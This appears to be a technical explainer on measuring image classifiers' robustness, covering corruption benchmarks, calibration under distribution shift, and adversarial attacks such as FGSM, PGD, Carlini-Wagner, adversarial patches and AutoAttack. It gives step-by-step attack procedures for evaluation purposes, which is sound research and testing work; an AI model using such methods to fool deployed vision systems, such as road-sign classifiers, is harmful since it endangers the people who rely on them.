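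Other papers report accuracy at individual severities instead of an mCE. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (September 2026) reports 53.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Its method keeps training the model on the corrupted test images, which the original protocol rules out, so this figure shouldn't be ranked with the others. *Later Is Better* (October 2026) also uses severity 5, with 5,000 images per corruption from two newer corruption sets. Accuracy at severity 5 alone isn't enough to calculate an mCE, which also requires results at the four milder levels.

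### Counting changes of label

For the image sequences of ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turn the number of label changes into a score. With m sequences of n frames for a perturbation p, the flip probability is

$$FP_p^f=\frac{\text{number of label changes}}{m(n-1)}$$

A label change occurs when f labels a frame differently from the previous frame or, in the noise sequences, from the clean first frame. Each sequence has n − 1 comparisons, so the denominator is the total number of comparisons across all sequences.

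When the picture changes size, ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6%, or nearly five label changes in a sequence of 31 frames. Dividing this by AlexNet's 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66% for scaling. Its mean flip rate over the ten perturbations is 72.8%, compared with 58.0% for ResNet-50.

Dividing by AlexNet's rate matters more here than in mCE. AlexNet changes its label in 30.1% of comparisons under shot noise and 4.9% under brightness changes, so an extra flip in a brightness sequence counts about six times as much as one in a shot noise sequence.

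One network can be more stable than another but less accurate. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

A third measure tracks how much the five highest-ranked classes change order. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between a network's layers, to VGG-19 worsened this measure from 78.6 to 80.5 but slightly improved the mean flip rate, from 66.9 to 65.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations, which is consistent with the first result but not the second.

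### When equal weights give the wrong ranking

mCE gives each of the 15 corruption errors the same weight. VGG-19 with batch normalisation beats ResNet-18 on this average, 81.6 to 84.7. On pixelation alone it loses, 85 to 80, which means that it misclassifies about 61% of pixelated images and ResNet-18 about 57%. A company that classifies enlarged thumbnails should prefer ResNet-18, despite its worse mCE.

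On the other 14 types, VGG-19 with batch normalisation leads ResNet-18 by 3.5 points on average. If those types share the remaining weight equally, ResNet-18 comes out ahead only when pixelation carries more than about 41% of the total weight in the intended use. Moderate changes to the weights therefore don't reverse this ranking, but much smaller changes would reverse the ranking of two models within a point of each other.

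A user who knows how often each corruption occurs, and what each mistake costs, can calculate something more useful:

$$\text{expected cost}=\sum_{c,s}w_{c,s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\big(y,f(c_s(x))\big)\right]$$

Here w is the frequency of corruption c at severity s, c_s(x) is the image corrupted in that way, and L(y, k) is the loss for answering k when the correct label is y. Up to a constant factor, mCE is the version in which every mistake has the same loss and w depends only on AlexNet's error rate for that corruption type. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another then counts as much as mistaking a school bus for a bottle. That may be acceptable for a photo album but not for a roadside camera, and making the corrupted images more carefully would not fix it.

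A model can also have a good average score even if one corruption greatly reduces its accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, with 133 alterations to the images, and reported the worst single drop in accuracy alongside an average. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, Molmo2-8B had the third-lowest average damage of the nine models in the main comparison but the largest single drop, 33.9 percentage points from a clean accuracy of 88.4%. Only six of the 133 alterations cut its accuracy by more than a tenth.

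Six bad alterations out of 133 barely change an average, but a product whose software applies one of them to every image would fail constantly. The largest drops in the study came from resampling and geometric distortion, which an ordinary image-processing pipeline can easily introduce. A tester who looked only for visibly degraded images would have missed some of the dangerous cases. The nine models lost 8.1 points on average under the mildest frosted-glass blur, but only 1.6 under the strongest darkening.

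Saxena and colleagues also replace AlexNet as the baseline. They divide each model's drop in accuracy under corruption by the accuracy it gains from seeing the picture, so 100% means that the corrupted picture is no more useful than no picture. This suits models that can guess many answers from the question alone, but the score becomes unstable when the gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-like questions, Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from the pictures, and its average score is −6.8%, which would mean that corruption helped. The underlying change in accuracy is about half a point on 532 questions, which may well be chance.

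### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

An error rate counts all wrong answers equally, regardless of the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its top class. Confidence matters in practice because a system can send low-confidence cases to a person. That only works if confidence drops on the images the model is likely to get wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

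$$ECE=\sum_{j}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\right|$$

B_j is the set of predictions in bin j, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%. The other 40 are in a second bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 50%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured ECE on corrupted images. It tested a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, using 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption types at five severities. It compared the ordinary networks with several methods for getting better probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean validation images.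 Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

The table gives the ECE over the corrupted test sets. A quarter of the sets have a higher ECE than the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
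|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, whatever the method. Good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruption but much less well for strong corruption, probably because its constant is chosen using clean images. Ensembles held up best. Their advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

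Some newer networks don't follow this pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the test on ImageNet-C with all 19 corruption types, including the four meant for validation. ECE rose with severity for three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) but fell for three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which were underconfident on clean images.

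The fall in ECE is less reassuring than it seems, because corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence in these models too. The models were underconfident before corruption, so this shift toward overconfidence partly cancels the original error. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish underconfident models from overconfident ones.

Correcting the initial underconfidence can then make calibration worse on corrupted images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE under strong corruption, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error then rose with classification error for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, so the ImageNet pattern probably comes from training on very large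 numbers of similar images rather than from the architecture.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C, still rose with corruption severity for every method tested, including its own.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranks models for satellite images by accuracy and by ECE. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.4 to 0.6 in most conditions and about zero under severe sensor noise. The study also ranks the models by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters for sending doubtful cases to a person. On clean images, this ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy ranking. Under cloud and sensor noise, the correlation disappeared, and in some conditions it turned negative, falling as low as −0.53. In those conditions, the confidence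 scores of more accurate models tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

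## How are adversarial test images made from a model's gradients?

An adversarial attack uses the model's gradients to find the changes to an image that increase its loss the most. It therefore requires access to the model, unlike a corruption program, which takes only an image and a severity.

An attack uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, then changes the pixels to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed. Training uses the same algorithm to compute the gradient for adjusting the weights.

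For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient g is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. If one entry is 0.2, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002. If the entry is negative, lowering the pixel value raises the loss. A higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, doesn't guarantee one.

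### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write L(x, y) for the loss on image x with correct label y. Close to x, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. The best choice for δᵢ is +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

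$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Each term of the sum is then ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted rise in loss is

$$\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

All the terms are positive, so thousands of tiny effects add up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with random noise, whose effects mostly cancel, and also derives the best step for other norms. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's L2 length.

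*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a widely used attack library, but its printed FGSM formula omits the sign function. Anyone who implemented that formula would change each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, so ε would no longer be the size of the change.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with four inputs decides whether a picture shows a bus. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.2. A positive score means "bus". The attacker starts with a picture of a bus and lowers its score by moving each input by ε = 0.01 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

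| Weight | Input before | Product before | Input after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| −1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| −2 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| Score (sum − 1.2) | | 0.50 | | 0.42 |

The score falls by 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.08, and the answer is still "bus". If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence drops from 62% to 60%. The loss rises by 0.031, compared with the 0.030 predicted by the linear formula.

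Suppose the classifier instead has 1,000 inputs, with the same average weight size of 2 and the same starting score. The attack then lowers the score by 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20, from 0.50 to −19.5, although no input changes by more than 0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.6.

This overstates the effect for real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to argue that the effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected them, because networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights. The typical weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so the effect grows only with the square root. In the example, the average weight would fall from 2 to about 0.13, and the attack would lower the score by about 1.3, which is still enough to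 change the answer.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that common architectures show this square-root growth before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but faded when they penalised large gradients heavily enough.

### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, whereas some researchers had suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. Many networks are built from units that pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the whole network is linear within each small region of image space. Designers favor such units because they make training easier. If a network stays close to linear over a distance of ε, the arithmetic of the bus classifier also applies to it.

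"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to a linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. For this model, FGSM finds exactly the change that increases the loss most when no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

They then attacked models that classify all ten digits, using the same ε. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

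These budgets are large. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the perturbation is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

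Two other results support the explanation better. A radial basis function network responds strongly only near stored patterns, so it is far from linear. It still misclassified 55.4% of its MNIST adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Training the maxout network with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

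FGSM's success doesn't prove the linearity explanation, because almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. The loss would have to stay linear as far as ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear prediction closely matched the measured damage for small perturbations. But attacks that take many small steps often do much more damage than a single large step, and if the loss were exactly linear, both would lead to the same image.

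Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training leaves networks so sensitive to them. Wiyatno and colleagues, who considered the question open in 2019, list other proposals, including that networks memorise the training images or rely on patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### Projected gradient descent

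FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and then moves as far as the budget allows. By the time it gets there, the gradient may point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, recomputes the gradient along the way:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

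Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back to within the budget. With an L-infinity budget, the attack runs as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Reset any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest permitted value.
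5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the model still gives the right label, start again from a new random point.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale has to stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 107. The second would move it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. Because the other pixels have also changed, the gradient for this one may now be negative, in which case the next step moves it back to 106. FGSM would instead move the pixel from 100 to either 108 or 92 in a single step.

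Mądry and colleagues tested networks that they had trained on PGD examples to make them robust. The table shows their accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | – | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | – | 90.4% |
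| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | – | 89.3% |

An FGSM test alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. The gap on MNIST is smaller, at 6.3 points, but the error rate more than doubles, from 4.4% under FGSM to 10.7% under a stronger attack.

PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, but it takes more computing time. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) measures the computation an attack requires by counting the gradients it computes. FGSM computes one per image, so 10,000 test images take 10,000 gradients. PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts takes up to 20 million for the same images.

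FGSM is often enough to show that a model is fragile. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. But it can't show that a model is robust, because a model that withstands one gradient step may still fail on other perturbations within the permitted range. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks learned to resist those examples but had no robustness to PGD. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise against using FGSM as the only attack.

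PGD can miss errors too. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar, which suggests that more starts would rarely help. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Similar losses are also weak evidence that PGD has found the worst errors when a model's gradients are misleading.

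### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and tries to cause an error within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead return to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. They minimise

$$\|\delta\|+c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The function f measures how far the network's raw output for t, before conversion to probabilities, falls below the highest raw output for any other class. It reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant c sets how much success matters compared with staying close to the original. The search fails if c is too small and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large, so Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

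Carlini and Wagner keep the pixels valid by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. In one set of experiments, they tried 20 values of c, the weight given to causing a misclassification relative to keeping the perturbation small. They ran 10,000 steps for each value, which took 200,000 gradients for a single image.

The result for each image is a distance. Suppose five images have distances of 0 (the model was already wrong), 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The median is 0.4. The same distances also give the accuracy at every budget, such as 60% at a budget of 0.3 and 40% at 0.5, whereas PGD would have to run again for each budget.

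A weak search finds larger distances than necessary, which makes the model look more robust than it is. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed the label at an average distance of 0.32, while DeepFool, an earlier attack, averaged 0.91 on the same network.

### The settings behind a robust accuracy

Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was weak, so a reader needs to know how the testers ran the attack.

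**Norm and budget.** An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11. The same L2 budget, spread evenly, allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. An L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to shift every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels, but every value of a 224-pixel ImageNet image by only a third of a level.

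Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget to check that it does. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy well above random guessing means the attack has failed. Mądry and colleagues found such a case in a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

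Some testers choose a separate budget for each model. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets its L-infinity budgets so that the best attack leaves each model with about 50% accuracy. This is a good way to compare attacks, but the resulting accuracies can't be used to rank the models.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, so it changes the image to lower the model's loss for that label. The difference is large on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute, a similar-looking breed. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images without limiting how much each method could change the image.

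| | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, success rate | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated FGSM, success rate | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner, average L2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The same network can therefore look very weak or almost fully robust against FGSM, depending on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack is in principle always at least as easy as a targeted one, but in practice the untargeted search sometimes does worse. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a 40-step targeted attack reduced accuracy to 92.7%, while the untargeted version reduced it to 93.2%, so a thorough test includes both.

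Carlini and colleagues say that attacks at 8/255 generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps of one pixel level each. They suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too low. Step size also matters, because seven steps of two levels cover only 14 levels, which isn't enough to cross the 16-level range from 92 to 108.

Testers also have to decide when to check the label. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly at every step from every starting point. Checking only the final image can give a higher accuracy, because a model may misclassify the image at step 12 but classify it correctly at step 40.

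An attack that skips clipping can produce pixel values below 0 or above 255, which an 8-bit image can't store. This gives it more freedom than a real attacker would have, so the reported accuracy may be too low. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo part of the attack and raise the accuracy. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers don't say whether pixel values were rounded.

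At 8/255, rounding usually matters little, and it can't push a value outside the budget because the limits are whole levels. With very small budgets, rounding can determine whether an attack succeeds. The attack by Rusak and colleagues that cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 18.1% moved each value by about a quarter of a level, so rounding would restore every original 8-bit value and bring the accuracy back to 75.2%. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting successes. If rounding spoils an attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

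Robust accuracy normally counts images the model already misclassifies as failures, as in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), but other papers report attacks on only the images the model classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 45.8% over all images, but about 52% over the images it classified correctly before the attack, which were 87.3% of the total. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers also count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong, so an attack could count as successful for correcting a mistake.

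Stricter image selection inflates the result further. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* uses 496 images that all five of its classifiers labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence, so that random changes are less likely to cause errors. Such images tend to be far from any that the models would misclassify, so models will look more robust on them than on an ordinary test set.

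Papernot and colleagues give an example sentence for reporting results, which names the software version, the attack (FGSM), the perturbation budget (0.3) and the accuracy (97.9%). They also ask for details of the data and its preprocessing, without which readers can't tell how large a change of 0.3 is. Even with those details, 97.9% accuracy would only show that the model resists an attack that takes a single gradient step.

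## Why can one fixed set of adversarial images not measure every model?

ImageNet-C tests every model on the same corrupted images, such as a school bus in fog, but an adversarial image of the bus depends on the network whose gradients the attacker followed. The attack moves the image towards the nearest images that network misclassifies, and another network's errors may lie in other directions.

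Take again the bus classifier with four inputs, whose weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. With ε = 0.01, an attack can lower its score by up to 0.08. A second classifier with weights 2, 1, 3 and 2 is equally sensitive, since an attack computed against it can lower its score by the same amount. But if the attacker saves the image computed against the first classifier and tests the second on it, the second classifier's score drops by only 0.02. The second classifier looks four times as robust only because the image was computed against the first.

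A saved set of adversarial images therefore measures transfer, which is how often changes computed against a source model also fool a different model.

### The source model affects the ranking

In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) ran PGD against several ImageNet networks and tested the other networks on the resulting images. The table shows the percentage of images that each network got wrong, counting only those it had classified correctly before the attack.

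| Source model | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0 | 41.7 | 68.9 | 55.5 |
| Inception v3 | 32.7 | 100.0 | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 54.2 |
| VGG19 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 82.5 | 100.0 |

Every network ranks last on the images computed against it, and the order of the others depends on which network the images were computed against. VGG19 beats DenseNet-121 on images computed against ResNet-50 but loses to it on images computed against Inception v3. Images computed against VGG19 also make a harder test, fooling other networks about twice as often as images computed against Inception v3.

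How a network was trained also affects which adversarial images fool it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that images computed against adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples generated against them during training, transfer poorly to ordinary networks. A fixed set built from an adversarially trained network could therefore rank an ordinary network first, even though direct attacks usually reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

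### DAmageNet

Chen and colleagues published a fixed set called DAmageNet, which contains an adversarial version of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, all computed against VGG19.

The attack is designed to transfer from VGG19 to other networks. It disturbs the network's heat map, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the score for a class. Different networks have similar heat maps for the same photograph, so an attack that disturbs one may disturb the others too. The attack takes small gradient steps that weaken the heat map for the correct class relative to the one for the runner-up class and also raise the usual loss. It also computes gradients on dimmed copies of the image, which makes the changes less specific to VGG19.

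The table gives error rates in per cent for some of the networks they tested.

| Network | Clean images | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (source) | 38.60 | 99.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.65 | 93.94 |
| NASNet-Large | 17.77 | 86.32 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.35 | 70.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising layers, adversarially trained | 32.20 | 35.40 |

Each of the 13 ordinary networks misclassified more than 85% of the images. The error rate of the ResNeXt-101, whose extra layers filter its internal signals, rose by only 3.2 percentage points.

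The attack never used this network's gradients. A direct attack would probably find many more errors, so 65% is likely too high an estimate of the network's robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 directly with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to 27.6%.

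The small rise is also hard to reconcile with another finding by Croce and colleagues, that adversarial images made to fool ordinary networks transfer strongly to adversarially trained ones. The two studies used different networks and budgets, which may explain the discrepancy.

DAmageNet's changes are larger than those in most ImageNet attacks. The root mean square change averages 7.23 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, and the largest change in an image can't be smaller than the root mean square change. So a typical DAmageNet image exceeds a budget of 4/255, and DAmageNet error rates shouldn't appear next to results at that budget.

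Users should also say which version they tested. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier set of the same name, with 96,020 images and an average change of about 3.8.

### ImageNet-Patch

An adversarial patch changes one small area of an image by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone could print it and stick it on a road sign. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each designed to make networks give a particular label, such as "banana" or "cellular phone". A patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

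To make a patch δ, they minimised the loss for the target label t over three networks and 20 photographs at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20}L\big(x_j\oplus A\delta,\;t;\;\theta_m\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of a network (AlexNet, ResNet-18 or SqueezeNet), A is a random rotation and shift, and ⊕ pastes the patch over the image. Averaging over rotations and shifts keeps the patch effective when it is placed elsewhere in the image. Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch onto the same 5,000 validation images, at random positions and angles, to get 50,000 test images.

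| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with patch (%) | Target label given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (source) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-18 (source) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |

ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have the same clean accuracy, but GoogLeNet scores 18 points higher on the patched images. This gap is poor evidence that GoogLeNet is more robust, because Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on ResNet-18 and not on GoogLeNet.

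The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 13 points of accuracy but almost never gave the target label. Pintor and colleagues infer that patches still cause other errors in such networks. Part of the loss may come simply from the patch hiding part of the object, which even a blank patch can do. As a control, they also tested 127 models with patches of random pixels. A model's clean accuracy predicted its accuracy on patched images well with these patches, but less well with the optimised ones.

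### What fixed sets are good for

Accuracy on a fixed set is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the images stay within the stated limits and keep their labels. As with FGSM, the test can therefore show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust.

A fixed set is useful for screening. Testing a model on ImageNet-Patch takes 50,000 predictions and no gradients, so a developer can do it before spending hours on direct attacks. Pintor and colleagues recommend it for this purpose and say that attacking the model itself is more accurate. A fixed set also imitates an attacker who can't see inside the target model and has to prepare images on public networks. The result applies to attackers who pick similar source models.

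A fixed set of adversarial images is not a fair test of a model that has trained on it. Chen and colleagues suggest using DAmageNet for adversarial training as well as for benchmarking, but a network trained on images computed against VGG19 may have learned only to handle that kind of perturbation.

Some studies call their tests attacks even though they don't search for images that fool each model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) reports "attack success rates" for 36 models on alterations such as geometric masks, artistic renditions and the ImageNet-C corruptions. DINOv2-G had the lowest average rate, 10.3%. The alterations don't depend on the model, so they compare models fairly, as a corruption test does, but they don't show how DINOv2-G would do against PGD.

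### How a fresh attack can still flatter a model

Attacking each model directly removes the transfer problem, but the attack can still fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues described one such failure, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so its pattern of pixel changes depends on that label. A network trained on many FGSM images can learn to infer the label from the pattern, and may then classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Computing the loss with the network's own prediction instead of the correct label prevents this, and attacks with many steps produce patterns that are harder to learn.

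A network can also have errors close to an image that its gradients don't lead to, which is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that adversarial training with a single-step attack can cause this, because the network learns a loss that curves sharply around the training images. One step along the gradient is then a poor way to find an error, though the network may still misclassify images computed against another network.

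Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 for defences that make gradients useless to an attacker. Croce and colleagues name three designs that tend to do this:

- Some defences round the input to a few levels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
- Some add randomness, so the gradient changes from run to run. An attacker can average many gradients. Croce and Hein averaged 20 at each step, and one defence with a reported accuracy of 52.8% fell to 26.3%.
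- Some solve an optimisation problem for every image before classifying it, which makes the gradient very expensive to compute. Attackers usually have to write a special loss for each of these.

Large raw outputs can hide the gradient even in a network with an ordinary design. Suppose a network's three highest outputs are 8 for the correct class, 5 and 2. The correct class gets a probability of about 95%, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is proportional to the remaining 5%. Multiplying every output by 100 leaves all the predictions unchanged but shrinks the remaining probability to roughly 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

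Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but other attacks with the same budget reduced it to 40.2%. They also showed that dividing the model's outputs by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't need to find the right settings for each model. It combines four attacks:

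1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
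3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the raw outputs z. Its basic form is

$$DLR=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

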